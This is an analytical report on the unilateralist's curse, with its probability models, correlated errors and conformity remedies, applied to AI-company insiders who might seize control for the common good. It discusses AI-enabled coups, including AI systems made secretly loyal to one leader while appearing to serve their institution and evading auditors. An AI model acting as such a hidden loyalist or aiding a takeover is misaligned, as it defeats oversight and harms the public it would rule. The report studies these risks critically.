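# The unilateralist's curse and AI insiders who would seize control for the common good

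## What the unilateralist's curse is and how an AI insider could face it

The unilateralist's curse arises when several well-meaning actors can each take a far-reaching step without the others' agreement. The actor who judges the step most favourably decides for everybody, so the group takes such steps more often than is best. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduced the problem with an invented case about the climate.

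Suppose that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet on its own by releasing sulphate aerosols, which are fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation considers this separately, and nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits of a cooler planet outweigh the harms and releases the aerosols, and the global average temperature drops by almost one degree.

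The twentieth nation may be right, but the problem is that any one nation can act alone. If the scheme would do harm, one mistaken estimate is enough to bring it about, even if the other nineteen nations judge correctly. If it would do good, a few over-cautious nations hardly matter, because another will almost certainly act. Overestimates of the scheme's value therefore matter much more than underestimates. Even if each nation had only a one-in-twenty chance of mistaking a harmful scheme for a good one, and they erred independently, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 64 per cent.

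The initiative is the step in question, and it happens if at least one actor takes it. Bostrom and colleagues measure its value by its contribution to the common good, and they assume that this value is the same whoever acts. An able actor is a person or group that could carry out the initiative without the others' agreement; the climate case has twenty. A naive actor acts whenever their own estimate of the value is above zero and ignores what the others' restraint implies. The problem can also arise when the stakes are low. In another of the paper's examples, a sports team plans a surprise party for its coach, and one player, who thinks it would be more fun for the coach to know, lets word slip.

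The same problem occurs in reverse when any one actor can block an initiative. In these spoiler cases, the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome, and too little gets done. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the beloved god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest presumably explains many vetoes, but some may reflect an honest difference about the common good. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by arguing that the text would hinder peace talks. Spoiler cases show that the theory applies to any arrangement in which one extreme estimate settles the outcome, and is not a general argument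 for doing nothing. The proposed remedy, a "principle of conformity", applies to lone blockers as much as to lone actors.

### The winner's curse

Bostrom and colleagues modelled their idea on the winner's curse, an older idea from the study of auctions. It is the tendency of the winning bidder to have overestimated the item's value and overpaid. Thaler and Imas (2025) recount in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* that engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield discovered it. In the 1950s and 1960s, oil companies bid against one another for drilling rights in places such as the Gulf of Mexico, and the engineers noticed that the sites their company won usually held less oil than it had hoped for. They worked out that the company won the sites where its own geologists had been unusually optimistic, so these sites were not a random sample of the ones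 it had bid on.

This can happen even if no bidder is a poor judge of oilfields. In *The Winner's Curse*, the economist Richard Thaler (1988) supposes that a tract is worth the same to every bidder and that the experts' estimates are correct on average. Some estimates will still be far too high, and the firms holding them will tend to bid the most. Extra bidders make the problem worse. The Atlantic Richfield engineers remarked in 1971 that a firm might feel fine about winning a tract against two or three rivals but ought to feel ill if it beat fifty.

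Thaler describes a classroom experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to business students in 48 separate auctions. The students' guesses at the value were too low on average, at $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the typical winner still lost about two dollars.

Evidence from real oil leases is less clear. One study in Thaler's survey examined 1,223 Gulf of Mexico leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease; 62 per cent of the tracts were dry. A second study of the same sales used a different discount rate and price assumptions and found that the firms made money overall. Even so, 12 of the 18 frequent bidders would have earned more by lowering all their bids. The estimated cost of the curse to the industry therefore depends on these assumptions, but most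 of the frequent bidders seem to have bid too high, as the theory predicts.

The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse share a structure but differ in what the actors want. A bidder tries to buy only if the purchase will be good for the bidder, while an actor in the unilateralist's curse tries to take the initiative only if it will be good for everyone. The second aim may be morally better, but it also changes who is harmed by a mistake. An oil company that overbids loses its own money, and if it does so often enough, it will either learn to bid less or go out of business. When a nation misjudges a plan to cool the planet, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, and the nation may not get another chance.

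The unilateralist's curse can arise even when every actor has good motives and sound judgement. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, every actor cares only about the common good and is as likely to underestimate the action's value as to overestimate it. A sincere actor with a long record of balanced judgement can still hold the highest estimate in the group on the one occasion that counts. An actor therefore can't answer the argument by pointing to their own good intentions.

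The unilateralist's curse can also arise in groups that judge well, as groups often do. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that if people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, their pooled verdict becomes more reliable as their number grows. Bostrom and colleagues describe their curse as the obverse of this theorem. Adding people to a group improves its average estimate, but it also pushes the highest estimate further above the truth. Where anyone can act alone, the highest estimate takes effect, so the group may get no benefit from its better average.

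The damage depends partly on whether others can undo the step. If they can, the group wastes effort on repairs, or some members keep acting while others keep undoing what they did. If the step is irreversible, the group can't correct the judgement of its most optimistic member.

### The insider's situation

Some writers on AI worry that an insider at an advanced AI company could take this kind of irreversible initiative. An insider is a leader, employee or faction with privileged access to the company's systems or decisions, and might use that access to seize control, meaning to take power over a state or the world without legitimate authority. This report is about insiders who sincerely believe that doing so would be good for everyone.

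The companies in question build the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier models. California law uses a similar definition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the state counts as a frontier developer any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model using very large amounts of computing power, and it separately classes those with annual revenues above $500 million as large developers. Few organisations can afford to compete at this level. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. When the White House gathered the signatories of its voluntary AI accord in December 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force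 sets deadline for external auditor* listed six: SpaceX, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which mainly makes chips.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think the number may shrink further. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they point to rising costs, the chance that governments will merge projects for security, and the chance that the first company to automate AI research will pull away from the rest. They also list reasons to expect the opposite, including the falling cost of imitating last year's best model and the possibility of theft, but judge them weaker. Cotra (2026) estimates in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been within a few months of one another over the past couple of years. She adds that if AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically, the same few months' lead could become an enormous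 gap in capability.

Forethought identifies three ways in which very advanced AI would make a coup by a small group more likely. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse an order, and an AI workforce loyal to a single leader would remove that check. An AI system could also appear to serve the institution using it while secretly working for somebody else, and outside auditors with weaker AI might fail to notice. Finally, a few executives or officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves, which would be far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. These three risks reinforce one another, and Forethought thinks the danger extends to established democracies. It also warns that whoever took power this way might hold it indefinitely, since loyal AI systems could replace even the allies the new ruler had needed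 at the start.

All of this presupposes AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, when the study appeared. AI has since made some progress towards that level. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors, and acknowledges that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside the labs. Even with far more capable AI, a company leader might not succeed in seizing control. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that AI vastly more capable than humans arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve a company leader alone account for only about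 8 of those percentage points, mainly because a government can see a company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. The figures rest largely on gut feeling, as nonplus says, and they cover takeovers from every motive, including selfish ones.

Forethought's study discusses motives only briefly, in a footnote. It describes one possible reason for attempting a coup as the belief that not seizing power would lead to catastrophe, but includes no claim about how common people with this motive are. An invented scenario elsewhere in the study suggests what such a person might look like. Dr Nathan Reeves, the head of a national AI project, fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, and secretly arranges for the systems his project builds to be loyal to him. When the President moves to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves takes over and promises a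 "more rational governance structure". His first step is defensive, and his reasons at each stage make sense without assuming that he wants power for its own sake.

In the curse's terms, seizing control is the initiative, and the able actors are the few people, in one company or several, in a position to attempt it. Each would have to estimate what their own rule would bring compared with what would happen without it. There is no close precedent, so sincere estimates could differ widely, and a wide spread puts the highest estimate far from the truth. Someone like Reeves would know that he was convinced, and he might also know that colleagues with similar access had seen much of the same evidence and held back. He may have understood something they missed, or he may be the twentieth nation, and the two would feel the same to him. This leaves open whether his conviction is a reason to act or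 a sign that he is the outlier.

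## Why the most optimistic actor decides: the mathematical model

Bostrom and colleagues use a short probability model to show how often an outlier decides the outcome, which depends on how many people could act and how widely their estimates differ. In the model, N actors are each able to undertake an initiative. Its true value, V*, is above zero if the initiative would do good on balance and below zero if it would do harm. No actor knows V*, so each forms an estimate, which equals V* plus a random error. The errors are independent, so one actor's error carries no information about another's. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

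The basic model assumes that every actor is naive, meaning that none of them considers what the others' restraint implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the result depends on this assumption. Actors who take the others' restraint into account do better.

### From one actor to twenty

Suppose that the initiative would do harm, so V* is negative. An actor mistakes it for a good one if their error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means an error greater than −V*. If V* is −1, for instance, any error above +1 will do it. F(−V*) is the probability that the error stays at or below that level, so the probability that a single actor goes wrong is

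p = 1 − F(−V*).

The group avoids the harm only if every actor judges correctly. Each does so with probability 1 − p, and because the errors are independent, all N do so with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one actor goes ahead, and the probability of that is

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues use errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. About 84.13 per cent of such errors lie below +1, so a lone actor wrongly goes ahead with an initiative whose true value is −1 about 15.9 per cent of the time. With two actors, the probability that both judge correctly is 0.8413 × 0.8413, or about 0.708, so the harmful initiative goes ahead 29.2 per cent of the time. The table continues the calculation and adds two columns, which the following paragraphs explain.

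| Able actors (N) | Harmful initiative (V* = −1) goes ahead | Nobody takes a good initiative (V* = +1) | Average error of the highest estimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 82.2% | under 0.001% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 96.8% | under 0.001% | 1.87 |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50 per cent with just four actors. The exact figure is 49.9 per cent, so it takes a fifth actor to pass 50, but the slip doesn't affect their argument. The risk more than triples between one actor and four, although no individual judges any worse, so the curse can be serious even if only a handful of people are able to act.

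*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, includes a proof that the probability rises towards certainty as N grows. As long as F(−V*) is less than 1, its Nth power approaches zero. The exception is when errors have a maximum size and the initiative's harm exceeds it. Then no actor could make a big enough mistake to go ahead, however many actors there were.

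The −1 in these examples measures harm relative to the usual size of an error. With five actors, an initiative worth −0.5 goes ahead about 84 per cent of the time, one worth −2 about 11 per cent, and one worth −3 less than 1 per cent. Multiplying each probability by the harm gives the expected loss, which is greatest at a true value of about −1. The model therefore predicts trouble where the harm is no larger than the ordinary disagreement about it, rather than well-meaning people constantly causing obvious disasters.

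That is less reassuring for unprecedented steps, because people can disagree very widely about them. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles, an initiative worth −2 goes ahead 57.8 per cent of the time instead of 11 per cent. The low figure for −3 also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, in which extreme errors are very rare. People who occasionally make enormous mistakes would take very harmful initiatives more often.

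### Why good initiatives hardly suffer

An individual in this model is as likely to miss a good initiative worth +1 as to take a harmful one worth −1. A group is more likely to take the harmful one, because it misses the good one only if every actor underestimates it enough to hold back. With five actors, that happens in about one in 10,000 cases.

The 2013 paper gives the expected result for naive actors as V*(1 − F(−V*)^N), the true value multiplied by the chance that somebody acts. For a good initiative worth +1, the expected result is 0.84 with one actor and almost 1 with five. For a harmful initiative worth −1, it is −0.16 with one actor and −0.58 with five. Adding four actors therefore increases the expected gain from the good initiative by 0.16 and the expected loss from the harmful one by 0.42.

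Whether extra actors do harm overall depends on the mix of initiatives. If those worth +1 and −1 are equally common, adding a second actor makes no difference on average, because the pair misses fewer good initiatives but takes more harmful ones, and the two effects cancel exactly. From the third actor on, the losses exceed the gains. The average result per initiative is 0.34 with one or two actors, 0.21 with five and 0.02 with twenty. A group that took every initiative would average zero, so twenty careful but naive actors gain almost nothing from their judgement. If most initiatives are good, a few extra actors may help. The curse makes harmful initiatives more likely to be taken, but a world with several able actors is not necessarily worse than a world with one.

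### The highest estimate and the majority

The effect arises because the highest estimate tends to overshoot the true value by more as the number of actors grows, as the last column of the table shows. The average overshoot is 0.56 standard deviations with two actors and 1.87 with twenty. A harmful initiative worth −1 goes ahead when the highest error is above 1. With four actors the highest error averages 1.03, so the chance that the initiative goes ahead is close to one half. The average rises slowly at larger numbers, and going from ten actors to twenty adds only a third of a standard deviation.

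The same arithmetic applies when one person chooses among several plans. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculate that the best-looking of three equally good options turns out, on average, 0.85 standard deviations worse than it looked, even though none of the three estimates is biased. The disappointment almost disappears if one option really is far better than the rest. An actor who has already selected the most promising of several plans may therefore have an inflated estimate of its value even before other actors are considered.

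Condorcet's jury theorem, by contrast, is about the majority. In the modern version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), members vote independently, and each has the same probability, greater than one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the group grows.

Both results can hold for the same five people. When the initiative is worth −1, each of them misjudges it 15.9 per cent of the time. If they vote, a majority backs it 3.1 per cent of the time. If they act on the average of their estimates, they go wrong about 1.3 per cent of the time. If any of them can act alone, the initiative goes ahead 57.8 per cent of the time. The group has the same information in all three cases, so the difference comes from the decision rule.

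### When one actor can block

The rule can also demand more than a majority, and in a spoiler case it demands everyone. An actor favours the initiative with probability 1 − F(−V*), so all N favour it with probability (1 − F(−V*))^N, and somebody blocks it with probability 1 − (1 − F(−V*))^N. For errors as likely to be too high as too low, 1 − F(−V*) equals F(V*). The probability that a good initiative fails is then

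1 − F(V*)^N,

which is the earlier formula with the sign of V* reversed. The lowest estimate now decides, and among five actors it is 1.16 standard deviations too low on average. The next table covers every rule that five actors could use, from letting anyone act alone to requiring all five.

| Actors out of five who must favour the initiative | Harmful initiative (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good initiative (V* = +1) fails |
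|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% |

The bottom row is the top row with its two entries exchanged. If the five permanent members of the UN Security Council judged resolutions only by the common good, with independent errors of this size, at least one of them would veto a good resolution worth +1 more often than not. A veto is therefore a poor general cure for the unilateralist's curse, although it would suit a decision where a mistaken "yes" does far more damage than a mistaken "no". Requiring just one other willing person, as in the second row, cuts the chance of the harmful initiative by more than two thirds and only slightly reduces the chance of a good one.

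### When actors share their mistakes

All these figures assume independent errors, and real errors are rarely independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but doesn't make their errors independent, because they may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same way of thinking about it. In that case, if one voter is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

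Each actor's error can be split into a part that everyone shares and a private part. The shared part raises or lowers all the estimates together, so only the private part pushes the highest estimate away from the rest. If the two parts have equal variance, any two actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Among five actors, the highest estimate is then 0.82 standard deviations too high on average, compared with 1.16 with independent errors. The chance that somebody takes an initiative worth −1 falls from 57.8 per cent to about 41 per cent, which is roughly the risk from three independent actors. If all five make identical errors, they all make the same choice, and the chance is 15.9 per cent, the same as for a single person.

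Shared errors also make majorities less reliable. In the same example, the chance that most of the five wrongly favour the initiative rises from 3.1 per cent when their errors are independent to about 11 per cent at a correlation of 0.5, and to 15.9 per cent when their errors are identical. Kaniovski (2008) proves a general result, in which positive correlation makes a jury less competent and adding members can make it worse until the jury reaches a certain size. He also identifies a family of cases in which correlation has no effect, so the harm depends on the form of the dependence. In the example, letting any one of the five act alone is still almost four times as risky as deciding by majority at a correlation of 0.5, and the two risks become equal only when all five make identical errors.

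Colleagues at one AI company probably share much of their error, since they see the same internal results and discuss them with the same people. Actors who relied on similar AI advisers might share more. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models marked 1,000 test items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Better AI advisers would therefore not necessarily give more independent advice.

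The figure of 2.2 can't be used as N in the formula for the curse, though, because it measures how much a panel gains from pooling its votes, and correlation reduces that gain faster than it reduces the risk from the highest estimate. By the same measure, five actors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.7 independent votes, but they are about as likely to take the harmful initiative as three independent actors. Both studies also concern test questions with known answers, and the errors of people considering a seizure of power could be more or less alike than errors on those questions.

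### What irreversibility adds

The formula assumes that each actor decides only once. In practice the option to act often stays open, so an actor who holds back can reconsider later, but one who has taken an irreversible step cannot. If five actors consider the same harmful initiative on four occasions, each time with a fresh and independent error, the probability that at least one of them acts is the same as for twenty actors deciding once, which is 96.8 per cent instead of 57.8. People's opinions are steadier than that, so the real increase would be smaller. But further occasions can't lower the risk, because one misjudgment is enough for an actor to go ahead, however often they held back before.

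If others can undo the step so that it does only a tenth of the original harm, the chance of a mistake stays the same, but the expected loss with five actors who each decide once drops from 0.58 to about 0.06.

Publishing dangerous knowledge is a clear example of an irreversible step. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* notes that one well-meaning scientist is enough to release such information permanently, and argues for more caution among authors and editors. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) advise that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it has larger consequences than overestimating it.

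Caution can also do harm, as in a 2013 case that Lewis and colleagues describe. Researchers believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence. This severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the organism, their tests contradicted the earlier findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The secrecy had slowed the work, but other scientists could still correct the mistake, which they couldn't have done if the researchers had published something truly dangerous.

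The case for waiting is weaker if a rival may act in the meantime. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers racing to deploy an AI that can do everything humans can, where a failure would ruin both of them. In ordinary investment theory, the worse an irreversible mistake would be, the stronger the case for waiting. In Tan's race, a developer who waits suffers the same catastrophe if the rival's system fails. The harm therefore counts equally against going first and going second, so however large it is, it gives neither developer a reason to hold back. This assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of failure, so it doesn't cover a rival who would hold back if the other did.

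Tan then supposes that a developer considers its own system safer than the rival's. This belief gives it an additional motive to go first, a "saviour premium" equal to the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference it sees between the two systems' chances of success. The worse the possible catastrophe, the stronger the motive. Tan presents the premium as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different. The premium requires only that a developer believe its system is the safer one, not that there be many actors or random differences between their estimates.

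## What an actor who knows of the curse should do

An actor who knows about the curse can correct for it without consulting anyone. The actor's choice matters only if nobody else acts, because otherwise the initiative happens anyway. People who hold back have often concluded that the initiative is a bad idea, so their restraint is evidence against it. The actor should therefore ask how good the initiative looks on the assumption that everyone else has considered it and declined. The actor can't yet know whether that assumption is true, but if it is false, the choice makes no difference.

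Careful bidders do something similar at auctions, which economists call bid shading. They bid what the item would be worth if their estimate were the highest, which is less than their original estimate. In a spoiler case, someone who could block a plan should instead suppose that everybody else supports it, and be more willing to let it through.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires under simple assumptions. As in the basic model, the actors' errors are independent and normally distributed. The true values of initiatives follow the same distribution, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, so good and bad initiatives are equally common. Every actor knows all this and how many others there are, and expects them to follow the same rule. A lone actor should then act on any estimate above zero. With two actors, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with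 four, only on one above about 1.

To see where the 0.54 comes from, suppose one of two actors has an estimate of exactly 0.54. Initiatives have an average value of zero and the estimate is noisy, so the actor's best guess at the true value is half that, 0.27. The actor's decision matters only if the other actor holds back, which means the other's estimate was below 0.54, perhaps far below. Accounting for this lowers the best guess to zero. An actor with a higher estimate still expects a gain after both corrections, and should go ahead.

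The higher threshold prevents more mistakes than it causes. Raising it from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four actors takes a harmful initiative worth −1 from 49.9 to 8.8 per cent. The chance that all four pass up a good one worth +1 rises from almost zero to 6.3 per cent.

The exact thresholds depend on the assumptions. In the 2013 version of the paper, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real actors would probably start from different expectations, rely on overlapping information and not know how many others there were. Allowing for this makes the model far more complex. The starting expectation alone can matter as much as the number of actors. If initiatives of a certain kind had an average value of −1 instead of zero, even a lone actor should act only on an estimate above +1. The original assumptions require the same caution of each actor in a group of four.

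### When everyone reasons this way

Reasoning from the decisive case is more puzzling when the evidence is a plain yes or no, because an actor can't wait for a stronger yes. The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* works through such a case, using a hypothetical example from Bostrom and colleagues in which scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publication could help people who want to develop defences or a weapon, and any of the scientists can publish alone.

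The mathematics comes from a 1998 study of juries by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. When a conviction must be unanimous, any juror can block it, so this is a spoiler case. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. Those votes are evidence of guilt, so a juror who takes them into account may vote to convict despite privately leaning towards innocence.

In the scientists' case, publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each scientist receives a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, which is right 75 per cent of the time. Each wants to publish if, given what they know, publication is more likely to be good than bad. The post looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no scientist could improve the expected result by changing only their own.

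Suppose first that three scientists each publish whenever their own signal is favourable. A scientist with a favourable signal changes the outcome only if the other two stay silent, which means both had unfavourable signals. One of those signals cancels the favourable one and the other remains, leaving only a 25 per cent chance that publication is good, so the scientist should stay silent. With fifteen scientists, thirteen unfavourable signals remain, and the odds against publication being good are about 1.6 million to one. Acting on one's own signal is therefore not an equilibrium, because a scientist who expects everyone else to do it has a reason not to.

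Suppose instead that everyone always stays silent. The others' silence then carries no information, because they stay silent whatever they have seen. For a scientist with a favourable signal, the probability that publication is good is again 75 per cent. That scientist should publish, so universal silence is not an equilibrium either.

The solution is to publish some of the time. A scientist with an unfavourable signal stays silent, and one with a favourable signal publishes with a probability r. At the right value of r, the others' silence is just informative enough to bring a favourable scientist's confidence down from 75 to 50 per cent. For this, the silence of all the others must be three times as likely when publication would be bad as when it would be good. With fifteen scientists, the condition is

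((1 − 0.75r) / (1 − 0.25r))^14 = 1/3.

The numerator is the chance that any one colleague stays silent if publication would be good, and the denominator is the chance that they stay silent if publication would be bad. The answer is r = 0.145, so each scientist with a favourable signal publishes about 15 per cent of the time. The table compares this with three other ways of deciding.

| How fifteen actors decide | Harmful step happens | Good step missed |
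|---|---|---|
| Each acts on a favourable signal | 98.7% | under 0.001% |
| Each acts on a favourable signal 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| One of them, chosen in advance, decides alone | 25% | 25% |
| They hold a majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Randomising cuts the risk of the harmful step by more than half. As more actors join, the risk levels off at about 42 per cent instead of climbing towards certainty. But only a vote makes real use of the group's combined evidence. When they randomise, the fifteen still make a mistake about 30 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25 per cent if they let one member decide and ignored everyone else's evidence.

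The equilibrium is also fragile. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that the best strategy for identical actors who can't communicate is an equilibrium if they all adopt it, but that when the strategy involves chance, one actor can change their own probabilities without worsening the expected result. If one of the fifteen scientists publishes on every favourable signal while the rest keep to the rule, the harmful step happens 55 per cent of the time instead of 43, and the group misses the good step 5 per cent of the time instead of 18. These changes cancel out, so one convinced actor could correctly argue that making an exception does not worsen the expected result. But if all fifteen accept that argument, the harmful step becomes almost certain.

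The 50 per cent threshold treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a wrongful publication is a little over twice as bad as a missed opportunity, the scientists should require 70 per cent confidence. A harmful publication then happens about 12 per cent of the time, and they miss a beneficial one about two thirds of the time. If a wrongful publication is at least three times as bad, the threshold is at least 75 per cent, so a favourable signal is never enough by itself and universal silence becomes an equilibrium. An actor should therefore not act alone on evidence of this quality when a step could do much more harm by going wrong than by not happening. Someone who believes that inaction would also end in disaster will set a lower threshold, and whether that is justified depends on whether the belief is correct.

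People may not reason this way in practice, although many participants in the mock juries of *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* voted against their own evidence, as the theory predicts.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do such calculations, because people only approximate ideal reasoners and the value of a real initiative rarely comes as a single number that different people can compare. Their principle of conformity therefore sets a goal but leaves the method open. When any one person can take or block an initiative, someone acting for the common good should become less likely to do so alone. The reduction should be large enough that, if everyone made it, the group would no longer be expected to act too often or too seldom.

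Deferring to prevailing opinion is only one way to comply with the principle. The simplest way is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. Talking also removes some of the strategic problems of voting without discussion. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* finds that jurors who can communicate may have good reason to vote honestly. However, actors may not know who the others are, and sharing the information is sometimes itself dangerous, as it would be for the scientists with the HIV variant. People can also still disagree after hearing all the same facts.

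The actors can also adjust their beliefs, either by reasoning from the case in which their own decision is decisive or by giving weight to other people's opinions. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people with the same starting beliefs can't knowingly disagree. If each knows the probability the other gives a claim, and each knows that the other knows it, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal. Such agreement would remove the curse, but real people have different starting beliefs and often can't tell what others sincerely think.

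The remaining option is for an actor to defer to a group, a procedure or another person, even while still convinced that the initiative is good. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Few moral theories would rule it out. A rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules that would work best if people generally accepted them, could treat deference as a moral rule in its own right. Others could treat it as a practical guide, because actors who follow it will more often do what is actually good.

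### Comparing the rules

The paper's oddest rule is that the tallest able actor decides and everyone else stays out. Height is unrelated to good judgement, but the rule works because the decision no longer goes automatically to the most optimistic person. The next table shows how well five actors would do under different rules, again assuming normally distributed values and errors. A group that took every good initiative and no bad ones would score the maximum, 100 per cent.

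| Rule for five actors | Share of the best possible result |
|---|---|
| Each acts on any estimate above zero | 53% |
| The tallest decides | 71% |
| Each acts only above the best threshold, about 1.1 | 83% |
| Majority vote | 88% |
| They average their estimates and act on the result | 91% |

Sandberg (2012) gives the same ranking in *Unilateralist*, a mailing-list message. He estimates that the shortfall roughly halves at each step down to the majority vote, though on these assumptions the reductions are between about 30 and 45 per cent. The threshold rule does surprisingly well for a method that requires no communication. It beats letting the tallest actor decide, whereas fifteen scientists acting at random did worse than one appointed decision-maker. The results differ because estimates vary in strength, so a threshold can let only the strongest lead to action, while yes-or-no signals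 can't be separated in this way.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the tallest-decides rule gives no protection if the tallest person is biased or incompetent, and that hardly anybody would agree to it. A majority vote is much easier to accept, and one extreme estimate can't sway it.

If a real vote is impossible, an actor can imagine one and go ahead only if a majority of those able to act would approve. This works as well as a real vote if the actor predicts the others' views correctly, but it gives no protection if the actor knows nothing about those views. In the model, a favourable estimate is a reason to expect that other people's estimates are favourable too, so anyone who favours the initiative will also predict a majority for it and act just as a naive actor would. Bostrom and colleagues therefore say that the rule restrains the most optimistic actors only if they realise that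 they are unusually optimistic. To realise this, an actor needs some outside sign, such as the known objections of colleagues or the fact that others with the same opportunity have declined it.

An actor can also defer to existing institutions, such as laws, customs and professional rules, as long as the curse would disappear if everyone did the same. After two published studies raised fears about biological weapons in the early 2000s, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that was easy to misuse. Where no suitable institution exists, people can create one. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and the following year they agreed on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference. Such rules are relatively easy to accept because many people already follow them. They can fail when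 a problem crosses borders, because each nation may obey its own laws while the most permissive nation decides for everyone. Some institutions are also biased.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that existing institutions often deal with the curse already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for further testing, even if others have dropped similar compounds, because the later stages exist to catch such dangers. Markets also benefit from entrepreneurs whose ideas most people consider worthless, even though most of these entrepreneurs fail. Armstrong sees three exceptions: rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He puts future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, in all three groups.

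Another objection to the principle of conformity is that people who defied the majority brought about much of what we now regard as progress.

### Who should have a vote

An actor who holds a real or imagined vote must also decide whose votes count. The basic rule in Bostrom and colleagues' paper counts only the actors able to take the initiative, who are often easy to identify, but the paper describes a case in which this seems wrong. Three actors could take an initiative, and a vote among them would approve it because two of them favour it, although almost all of the millions of people it would affect are opposed.

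The actors able to carry out the initiative may also be unusually optimistic about it as a group, since people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the means. AI companies could easily have this problem, because researchers who distrusted the effort to build very powerful AI had a reason to work elsewhere. A vote among insiders would therefore leave many of them out.

Political theorists have long debated whether everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. According to Warren's *The All Affected Interests Principle* (2017), the idea is appealing because people with a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives can govern themselves together, while those without one are likely to be at the mercy of forces they barely control. Laura Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), objects that being affected doesn't always entitle a person to a vote. A rejected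 suitor has no right to vote on whom somebody marries, and candidates for a university post don't help to choose the winner. She thinks that decision-makers should often consider the interests of the people affected, but that who should decide depends on the values at stake in each setting. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, is dissatisfied with both the principle and its main rival, which gives a vote to everyone subject to a decision.

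These objections have less force against giving the public a say in a seizure of control. A person has a prior right to choose a spouse, and a university has a recognised role in hiring its staff, but an insider has no comparable right to rule a country. The two principles would also tend to give the same result here, since the people a new ruler governed would be both affected by the decision and subject to it. Even someone who rejects both as general theories could conclude that two or three AI executives are too few to make the decision.

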